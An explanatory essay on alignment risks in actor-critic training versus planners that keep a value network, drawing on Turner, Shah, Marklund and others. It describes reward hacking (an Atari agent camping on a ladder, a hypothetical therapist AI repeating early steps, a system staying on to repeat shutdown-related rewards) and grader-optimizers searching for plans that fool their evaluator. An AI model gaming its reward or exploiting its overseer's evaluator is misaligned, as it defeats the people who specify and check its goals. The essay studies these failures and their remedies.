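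In the third case, the planner makes the right choice because it is wrong about the reward. If it explores enough to visit state 2 twice, with a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate rises from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, and from then on it picks B. With two steps of lookahead, it would pick B immediately. Better planning or a better value estimate therefore makes the system worse by the designers' standards.

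*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a similar situation called *suboptimality alignment*. Its example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot is useful as long as it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. Once it learns otherwise, it stops cleaning.

The decomposition needs $U$ and $V_R$ to be on the same scale, which is awkward because a reward function that gave exactly twice the intended reward everywhere would produce the same best policy. Similarly, a specification gap that is equal at both states doesn't affect the choice at the fork. A large gap is harmful only if it changes how the options compare.

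### Classifying the errors

The table applies the definitions to a critic that engineers delete after training and to a value network that a planner keeps using. It covers only faults in the reward and the value estimate, so it omits cases where an actor misgeneralizes its goal even though both are right.

| Reward | Value estimate | Arrangement | Base objective against intention | Reward function and value function | Actor and grader |
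|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accurate | Either | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| Right | Wrong | Critic, deleted | Not outer | Inner, during training | Doesn't apply |
| Right | Wrong | Value network, kept | Inner or neither | Inner | Outer |
| Wrong | Accurate | Critic, deleted | Outer | Outer | Doesn't apply |
| Wrong | Accurate | Value network, kept | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Critic, deleted | Outer | Outer, and inner during training | Doesn't apply |
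| Wrong | Wrong | Value network, kept | Outer, perhaps also inner | Both | Outer, unless the errors cancel |

A perfect estimate of a wrong reward leads to misaligned behaviour in both arrangements. Suppose the specified reward and the value estimate at state 2 are both 2. A planner compares 1 with 2 and picks B. With a critic that has the same estimate, the expected gradient on the logit of A is $0.25(1-2) = -0.25$, so the actor learns to pick B too. This is true at every $\lambda$, because the critic's estimate matches the recorded rewards. Deleting the critic after training doesn't change the actor's behaviour, since the actor has already learned from the wrong reward.

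If the reward is right but the critic is wrong, the actor may still learn a bad policy. In the earlier calculation, an actor that stopped training after two updates picked the better action only 35% of the time. This isn't an outer alignment failure, because the base objective was right. It isn't strictly an inner alignment failure either, because an actor with a single adjustable number doesn't perform a search and so isn't a mesa-optimizer.

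*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* has two broader categories for such cases, both based on the *behavioural objective*, the objective that an agent's behaviour appears to optimize. An agent lacks *objective robustness* if its behavioural objective conflicts with the base objective. It lacks *capability robustness* if it pursues its behavioural objective badly in new situations. Inner alignment is the part of objective robustness that concerns mesa-optimizers.

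It can be hard to tell from an actor's behaviour what it is aiming for. An actor that goes to state 2 in 65% of cases may be aiming for state 2 and sometimes missing, or aiming for state 1 and usually missing. Formally, the behavioural objective is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring goals from behaviour, would recover. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* objects that it's far from clear what "perfect" means here.

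The usage from discussions of Byrnes's work fits systems that keep their value function when deployed. For a PPO agent, it can describe a fault in the critic during training, but the deployed actor has no value function to be aligned or misaligned. Turner's usage doesn't cover the critic, because it applies to graders that the trained system uses to make decisions.

### Is a value network an objective or a belief?

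People disagree most about cases where the reward is right but the planner keeps using a wrong value estimate. Whether such a case is an outer alignment failure depends on what role one gives the value network.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses designs in which programmers write the search algorithm and the network supplies only the objective. Programmers can then train the objective directly, so training corrects a bad reward prediction even if it happens to lead to a good action. But the training data still don't determine what the network should predict in unfamiliar situations. The network may also be unable to represent the base objective exactly, and the paper classifies the resulting *approximate alignment* as an inner alignment problem. If a value network is the planner's objective in this sense, its errors are inner failures.

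The same error is an outer failure only if we draw the boundary of the AI system differently. Suppose the system is only the planner, and the value network is the objective the engineers give it. In the original fork, a one-step planner then does exactly what they asked by choosing B, which has the highest estimate. The planner is perfectly aligned with its objective, but the objective is wrong. The grader works this way in Turner's account.

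A third option is to treat the estimate as a belief. A chess player who misjudges a position still wants to win. AlphaZero seems to fit this description fairly well, because its value network only stands in for real results that the search hasn't reached. An error in the network is then a lack of capability, and neither an outer nor an inner alignment failure. Hubinger's scheme treats capability robustness as a separate requirement because an agent with the right goals can still take disastrous actions by mistake.

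The belief interpretation is less natural for a one-step planner whose rewards all come later. It never compares its value estimate with a real reward when it chooses an action, so the estimate alone determines what it does. TD-MPC2 is an intermediate case because it adds a few steps of predicted reward to a learned value for everything after them.

Classifying the planner by its behaviour has the odd result that engineers can change its behavioural objective by changing the search depth, without retraining anything. With the original estimates, a one-step planner always goes to state 2, so its behavioural objective must rank state 2 higher. A two-step planner with the same value network always goes to state 1, so its behavioural objective must rank state 1 higher.

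In at least one case, a value estimate plainly became the objective. The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* had a length bias, which in ordinary PPO was an error in estimating a correct reward. A new training run then used the frozen critic's scores as the only reward, which made the bias part of the base objective and therefore an outer alignment failure.

A reward model trained on human judgments serves as the base objective from the start. *Risks from Learned Optimization* explicitly allows for a base objective that is learned rather than written by hand. An error in such a model is an outer alignment failure, even though it comes from imperfect learning, as a critic's errors do. Knowing whether a person wrote the faulty function or a network learned it is therefore not enough to classify the error.

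### When the reward already contains value

The opposite confusion is to put beliefs about what is useful into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small amount of this can be disastrous. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. An assistant that can't tell the difference may cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

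Their main example has three states. The *common* state gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental* state −1 and the *terminal* state $M$. In the common and instrumental states, the agent can choose "move" or "stay". From the common state, "move" reaches the instrumental state with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. From the instrumental state, "move" leads to the terminal state. From the terminal state, the agent always returns to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

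Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/48$. If the agent always moves, it spends 48 steps on average in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 19 over these 50 steps, or 0.38 per step, which is the best possible average. In general, the best average is

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

Because the task never ends, Marklund and colleagues define a state's value as the extra reward it brings compared with this average. The table sets the value of the common state to 0. The proxy is the reward the designers specify, and it differs from the true reward only at the instrumental state.

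| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.24 | 1 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.62 | 20 |

The instrumental state is unpleasant but valuable, because the terminal state comes next. A designer might therefore consider a reward of 1 reasonable for reaching the instrumental state, since it is only a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. But the agent can collect this reward at every step by staying there.

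| Behaviour | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy goes to the instrumental state and stays there forever, which gives the lowest possible average true reward. This can happen even when the value estimate is perfectly accurate for the proxy, so the error is in the specification and the failure is an outer alignment failure. An actor that learned from the proxy and a planner that maximized it would both stay in that state.

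The high value of the instrumental state does no harm in a value function. If a planner at that state uses the true reward and the values in the table, staying and moving both give a reward of -1 now. Staying leads to a state worth 18.24 and moving leads to one worth 19.62, so the planner moves. A planner counts the value of the state where its plan ends only once, but an agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there.

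The size of the effect depends on how hard it is to return to the terminal state. With a proxy reward of $M/20$ at the instrumental state, the agent gets stuck only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/19. At $\epsilon = 1/15$, the value in Marklund and colleagues' diagram, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 21 in proxy reward. That is 1.24 per step, more than the 1 per step for staying, so the agent keeps moving.

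They measure the degree of conflation by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale or an added constant, the proxy is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

At $\beta = 0$ the proxy is the true reward, and at $\beta = 1$ it is the value function. In the example with $\epsilon = 1/48$, $\beta$ is about 0.10, and any value above about 0.07 traps the agent. They prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

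### How value gets into a learned reward

Designers can make this mistake by hand, but a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can produce it too. Suppose a person compares two short clips that start in the same state and end in states $s$ and $s'$. People tend to consider what will happen next, so Marklund and colleagues assume that the person prefers the first clip with probability

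$$\sigma\big(V_*(s) - V_*(s')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The learning algorithm, however, assumes that the choice depends only on rewards within the clips, which gives $\sigma(\hat r(s) - \hat r(s'))$. It can fit the choices perfectly by setting $\hat r$ equal to $V_*$ plus a constant, and it will do so given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. In the example, treating value as reward traps the agent whenever $M$ is above about 1.02. Longer clips contain more real reward, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead.

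Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and cut off any further reward.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer. If the AI is rewarded for these early steps, it may earn more reward by repeating them than by curing the patient, who would then leave. Similarly, if designers want an AI system to shut down, rewarding steps towards shutdown could encourage it to stay on and repeat them.

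The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other settings where high-reward states are hard to revisit and valuable low-reward states are easy to revisit. They acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and leave experiments to future work.

Engineers can reward progress more safely by basing the bonus on *changes* in value, an approach Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. In the example, the agent would receive a bonus of 18.24 on reaching the instrumental state, nothing extra for staying, another 1.38 on reaching the terminal state, and a penalty of 19.62 on returning to the common state. The bonuses and the penalty cancel over each cycle, so always moving remains the best policy. They cancel even if the values are wrong, as long as the engineers use the same fixed estimates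 throughout.

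## Which arrangement carries the greater alignment risk?

Given the same wrong value estimate, a deployed planner is probably riskier than a trained actor if it can choose among very many plans and nothing checks the real outcome before it acts. Each decision gives the planner a new chance to pick a plan that the value network overrates. The actor stops using the critic when training ends, so it gets no new chances to exploit the critic's errors, but engineers also can't repair the actor by repairing the critic. The actor can therefore be the riskier of the two if engineers discover an error after deployment.

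### Searching for plans that fool the grader

Alex Turner objects to systems with an actor and a grader mainly because of what the actor is trying to do. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he describes someone who thinks of a few plans, rates them by gut feeling and picks the best. This person uses a grader but wants the plan to work. A *grader-optimizer* instead aims for the high rating itself, so a plan that is rated highly because of a grader's mistake meets its goal just as well, and a capable grader-optimizer will look for such a plan.

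Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. One cares about working hard and behaving well. The other cares about plans that his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first they act alike. Then the second child notices that his model of his mother gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. Once he is much cleverer, he finds that a plan to scribble certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees gets a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9. The child who values hard work has no reason to search for such plans.

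The argument relies on the optimizer's curse and on the huge number of possible plans. With ten actions per step, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps. Even if the grader wildly overrates only one plan in a billion, an exhaustive search will find about ten such plans. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These figures are his personal judgment, and no experiment supports them directly.

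His objection doesn't extend to critics used only in training. He told a commenter that he chose the word "grader" over "critic" because he sees no fatal problem in using an evaluative model to supply gradients to an actor.

However, training can also exploit an evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper directly provides its training signal, and less likely to if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. By this standard, DDPG's critic is highly exposed, because the actor is trained directly to maximize the critic's estimates. A PPO critic is much less exposed at $\lambda = 1$, where real rewards determine the average update. In both cases the optimization pressure on the critic ends with training, whereas a planner puts pressure on its value network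 for as long as it is in use.

### When better predictions lead to worse plans

*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes a general planner in which a world model generates plans and simulates their probable outcomes, and a separate utility function scores those outcomes. The planner executes the plan with the highest score. Engineers could make the world model much more accurate without correcting a bias in the utility function.

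The result can be worse than before. Suppose the planner has an ordinary plan that always works, with a true value and a score of 1. It could also try a trick. If the trick succeeds, the result has a true value of −1, but the biased scorer rates it at 3. If the trick fails, nothing happens, and both the true value and the score are 0.

| World model | Chance that the trick works | Expected score of the trick | Choice | Expected true value |
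|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 20% | 0.6 | Ordinary plan | 1 |
| Accurate | 90% | 2.7 | Trick | −0.9 |

The planner avoids the trick when the crude model gives it only a clumsy way of carrying it out, but the accurate model lets it find a reliable way. Better predictions don't help here because the original mistake was in the scoring.

An actor trained on the same biased scores might also learn to exploit them, but it would usually have to find the exploit by chance during training. A planner can choose the exploit the first time its world model predicts a way to carry it out, even if the system has never done anything similar.

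### Does AlphaZero fit the description?

AlphaZero resembles a grader-optimizer in that its search favours branches the value network overrates, even though no part of the program is trying to fool the network.

AlphaZero is a poor fit in other respects. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the next five moves, counting both sides, can be played in more than 50 million ways. AlphaZero examines about five million positions in a minute and follows some lines much deeper than five moves, so it leaves most possibilities unexplored. Its policy output determines which ones it explores, and the rules of chess determine the score of any finished game it reaches. It has no model of its own value network that it could use to find weaknesses.

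Turner himself expects the problem to be fairly mild when an agent has few actions to choose from. He also thinks a situation that manipulates a human judge would be far harder to construct in a video game than in the real world. KataGo's defeats show that even a board-game evaluator can badly misjudge some positions, but an opponent trained to find its errors had to steer the program into those positions.

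In the discussion of *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questions whether considering only two or three plans is safer in itself, since safety depends on how the system generates them. The plans might resemble ones that people or AI systems have tried before, which would make their results fairly predictable. Shah thinks this would improve safety for a while, until people wanted AI systems to come up with very novel plans. The plans might also come from a subset known to be safe, but someone would have to specify it. If the system's own values select the plans, those values may be wrong. And if nothing selects them strongly, the system probably isn't very capable.

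AlphaZero's policy output protects against value-network errors mainly because it learned from the program's own games. But a policy that imitates a planner can lose this protection. Suppose 1% of the policy's proposals exploit errors in the grader and therefore score higher than all the others. A planner that picks the best of ten proposals will choose one of these about 10% of the time. If the policy learns to imitate the planner's choices, about 10% of its proposals will exploit grader errors, and the planner will choose one about 63% of the time. After one more round of imitation, the planner will almost always choose one.

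AlphaZero's training normally interrupts this cycle. A move that looks good only because of a value error tends to lose games, and training on those losses lowers the estimate. The cycle could continue if the results don't expose the error, for instance because both sides in self-play misjudge the position in the same way.

### A policy's values can be wrong too

Shah's main reply to Turner is that the comparison is one-sided, because preferring one design requires comparing the risks of both. He argues that any powerful system has to select its plans very strongly for something, and that things go badly if that target is slightly wrong. A system that maximizes evaluations may choose plans that trick the evaluator, while a system with values of its own may have learned the wrong ones in training. To illustrate the second risk, Shah imagines an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work,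 enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

Turner thinks the risks differ in kind, because values can be imperfect without causing disaster. He describes a kind and considerate man who becomes abusive in one particular holiday home. If the man knows this and isn't already there, he will stay away. A flaw that appears only in certain situations may therefore do little harm if the agent's other values lead it to avoid those situations.

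Shah describes a different kind of flaw, in which a policy competently does the wrong thing. Suppose an agent photographs some diamonds during training, and its trainers reward it because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The agent may then learn to value pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them with all its ability. The CoinRun actor, which ran past the coin without consulting any critic, is a small example of this flaw.

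Another commenter, tailcalled, points out that even a child with good values can adopt a plan he overrates. The child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agrees this could happen but replies that the child isn't *looking* for such mistakes and would want to avoid them.

This distinction matters for an agent that can reflect on its own evaluations, but much less for a planner like TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 picks whichever candidate has the highest score, even though it has no desires in Turner's sense, including a desire to fool its value network.

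The boundary between the designs is hard to draw. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds directly. The program repeatedly modifies a plan, predicts the consequences and uses a learned component to evaluate them. Shah thought this loop looked like an ordinary grader-optimizer, but Turner disagreed. Either way, errors in the learned component can affect which modifications the loop keeps.

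A more practical difference is when the evaluator has to be reliable. An evaluator that engineers use only to train a policy has to be right about what the policy does in training, while one that a planner uses after deployment has to be right about every plan the system will ever consider, including plans it can generate only after it becomes more capable. This argument applies to value networks more directly than any other argument against planning.

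Shah answers first that a trained policy isn't automatically safe when it becomes more capable either, just as people who could edit their own brains might destroy themselves through carelessness. His second answer is that a good grader could inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan. It needn't be a fixed function, and it could reject plans that make the actor smarter without also improving the grader. Today's value networks fall well short of this, since AlphaZero's takes in a board position and returns a number.

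Charles Foster argues that both designs can go wrong in training, but only the grader-optimizer also has the problem of an actor working against its grader. Shah replies that two small discrepancies may be better than one large one. He also sees an advantage in keeping an evaluator, because it can favour plans that help people work out whether they want diamonds or sapphires, whereas engineers who train values into a policy have to decide which to reward. Shah is unsure which design is better, while Turner and Foster think grader-optimizers are unlikely to be the best choice.

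### Can developers do without planning?

Even if planning is riskier, it may be too useful to give up. One commenter argues that no known algorithm can safely replace it. Developers would then have to find a safe way to plan, unless planning turns out to be ineffective or everyone agrees not to use it. Wei Dai, another commenter, adds that an AI system that doesn't look for the best available plan could lose to a competing system that does.

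Turner objects to maximizing an evaluation over *all* possible plans, not to planning itself. He considers such maximization wasteful as well as dangerous, since the system has to defend its evaluator against its own search. He says he usually considers at most three plans himself. Dai doubts that searching less is enough protection, because people search only a little yet regularly talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies, and because an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does.

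Board games offer some support for both. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess without examining every line, so strong planning doesn't require exhaustive search. But AlphaZero needs far more than three candidate futures per move, and Leela Chess Zero finds some winning sacrifices only because its search overrides its policy, which gives safe moves higher probability.

### Errors that engineers can't cut out of a policy

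The main argument against trained policies is that their errors are harder to repair. In the fork example, suppose engineers discover after deployment that the estimate for state 2 should be 0, not 3. If the system is a one-step planner, they can correct the estimate, and the agent will pick the better action at its next decision.

If the system is the actor that stopped training after two updates, changing the critic has no effect, so the engineers have to resume training. With a perfectly accurate critic and the same learning rate, the actor needs three more updates to get above 50% and 16 to get above 90%.

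That actor has a single adjustable number. A large policy network has millions or billions, and usually no small group of them causes a particular bad choice. Retraining the network to change its behavior in one situation can also change its behavior in others, so the engineers have to test it again. They may not even notice the fault, because the actor outputs only a 65% probability for B, which doesn't show why it prefers B. A planner's scores show that it chose B because it rated state 2 at 3.

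### Reading and editing the critic

Some alignment researchers see this as a reason to prefer a system whose critic governs its behaviour. Overseers could show the critic many imagined situations, see which ones it rates highly, and correct the ratings they dislike. With a policy network alone, they would have to infer the system's goals from its actions.

Heroin is the standard counterexample. If the brain contains a critic that predicts how rewarding an experience will be, that critic would presumably rate heroin very highly, yet most people avoid it. Overseers who read only the critic would predict the wrong behaviour, and they might edit a harmless rating.

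A critic is meant to predict long-term return, which addiction makes low, but someone who has never taken heroin has no experience from which a critic could learn this. People avoid heroin largely because they can imagine what would follow or because someone has warned them. The two-step planner does something similar at the fork when it rejects state 2 even though its estimate for that state is still 3.

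A critic predicts behaviour well only to the extent that it determines behaviour. In a one-step planner that receives no immediate rewards, the critic determines every choice, so reading it shows what the planner will do and editing it changes what the planner does. Errors in the critic also do the most damage in this design. As a planner relies more on lookahead, these errors matter less, but the critic also becomes less useful for predicting what the planner will do.

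Editing individual ratings has another weakness. Once engineers correct the most overrated option, the planner may pick the next most overrated one instead. In the earlier example of one good move and 100 worthless ones with independent errors, the planner picks a worthless move 90% of the time. If engineers find the highest-scoring worthless move in each case and set its score to 0, the rate falls only to 67%. Correcting the top two reduces it to 40%. In a neural network, correcting one score may also make the scores of similar positions more or less accurate.

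### Planning inside the policy network

A system may still evaluate possible futures after its external planner is removed. According to the comment on the usefulness of planning, an agent may learn to plan internally as a cognitive strategy. For example, a policy network for chess could represent a candidate move in its early layers, the likely reply in its middle layers and the resulting threat in its later ones. It would then favour or reject the move partly because of where it leads. The network would have learned something like a search and an evaluator that its designers didn't build.

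Such a network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only limited lookahead. Unlike AlphaZero, it can't search further when a position is difficult. A language model that reasons in text is less restricted because it can write out several plans, criticize them and choose one. This may amount to planning even if its developers deleted the critic after training and run no search program around the model.

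People disagree about what counts as planning. A participant in a related discussion thinks AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, plans when it runs its tree search but not when it plays directly from its network. This fits how the external program works, but strong play without a search program is compatible with either view, because the network could look ahead internally or recognize patterns that usually call for a certain move.

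Sandmann and colleagues' puzzle results for Leela Chess Zero show that the network revises its ranking of moves from layer to layer, but they don't establish that it does so by simulating the opponent's reply. A better test would alter the network's internal representation of a later move and check whether its choice of first move changes, and whether equally large changes to its representation of unrelated parts of the board have little effect.

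If a policy looks ahead internally, it can have some of the weaknesses of both arrangements. Like a planner, it may favour futures it overrates, and like any trained policy, it has no separate value output that engineers can replace. Turner's distinction between being trained with a grader and being motivated by one also becomes harder to apply, because training with an external critic could produce a policy with its own evaluator. But limited internal lookahead compares far fewer futures than an external search, so the optimizer's curse should be weaker.

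### What each remedy costs

Most remedies can be used in both arrangements, but they act at different points.

| Remedy | Trained actor | Deployed planner | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward and retrain | Changes later updates | Changes predicted rewards and, after retraining, the values | A new training run, and knowledge of the right reward |
| Use pessimistic or ensemble values | Makes training targets more cautious | Lowers the scores of plans the networks disagree about | More computation, and good unfamiliar options lose out |
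| Keep the planner close to the policy | Doesn't apply without a planner | Excludes or penalizes unusual plans | The planner inherits the policy's blind spots |
| Limit the search | Doesn't apply without a planner | Reduces selection for errors | Weaker play, and fewer real outcomes found |
| Update values during deployment | Requires keeping the critic and continuing to train the actor | Corrects the estimates it acts on | Real mistakes, and behaviour that changes after testing |

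**Correcting the reward** is the only remedy in the table that addresses a wrong reward directly. Suppose the specified reward at state 2 was wrongly set to 2 and engineers correct it to 0. A two-step planner that uses the new reward changes its choice immediately. A one-step planner keeps picking B until retraining lowers its value estimate, which still reflects the old reward. An actor also has to be retrained. So does the policy output in a system such as AlphaZero, because it will otherwise keep directing the search towards moves that the old reward favoured.

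Pessimistic value estimates, which use the lowest of several networks' estimates, protect against errors that the networks don't share, but they also penalize anything unfamiliar. Suppose a familiar option is worth 1 and every network agrees, while an unfamiliar option is worth 2 and five networks estimate it at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5. The average estimate is correct, but a planner that uses the lowest one chooses the familiar option and gets 1 less than it could have. One of Turner's commenters suggests using a large, varied group of graders and an actor that looks for plans on which they agree, but suspects that a superintelligence could still exploit the group. Turner objects that the actor would still be working against its graders.

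**Staying close to the policy.** A planner can add $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to each action's estimated value, so that actions the policy rarely chooses need a much higher estimate to win. Suppose a well-trained policy picks A at the fork 99.9% of the time, while the estimates are still 1 for A and 3 for B. The planner then picks A if

$$\beta \ln\frac{0.999}{0.001} > 3 - 1$$

which requires $\beta$ to be above about 0.29. But the planner can't tell whether the policy avoids B for a good reason. If state 2 really were worth 3 and the policy had simply never discovered this, the same penalty would cost the agent 2 at every decision. A stronger penalty gives more protection against value errors and leaves less for planning to improve.

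**Limiting the search.** If the grader wrongly gives a high score to one plan in a million and the planner draws its candidates at random, the chance of drawing at least one such plan is 0.08% with 800 candidates and 99% with five million. Tree search instead moves towards high scores, so it may find a flaw much sooner, although a good policy output may keep it away from the flaw altogether. A limit on the number of candidates calculated this way is therefore only a rough guide.

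With less search, the planner also reaches fewer real outcomes, and more search did help KataGo against the loop attack. It may be better to limit how many plans the planner compares but let it follow each one further. Comparing fewer plans makes the planner less likely to choose one because the value network overrates it. Longer plans are more likely to reach a real reward, though they also accumulate more model error.

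**Learning after deployment.** The one-step planner at the fork corrected itself after two visits to state 2, but its learning rate of 0.5 would make most real systems unstable. At a rate of 0.01, it needs 110 visits, each of which yields 1 less than the better action would. Learning also makes safety tests outdated, because the system no longer uses the values that engineers tested.

This remedy can't help when the first mistake does irreversible damage. If going to state 2 destroys the robot or causes lasting harm to people, the correction has to come before the first visit, from simulation, longer lookahead or a person who stops the action.
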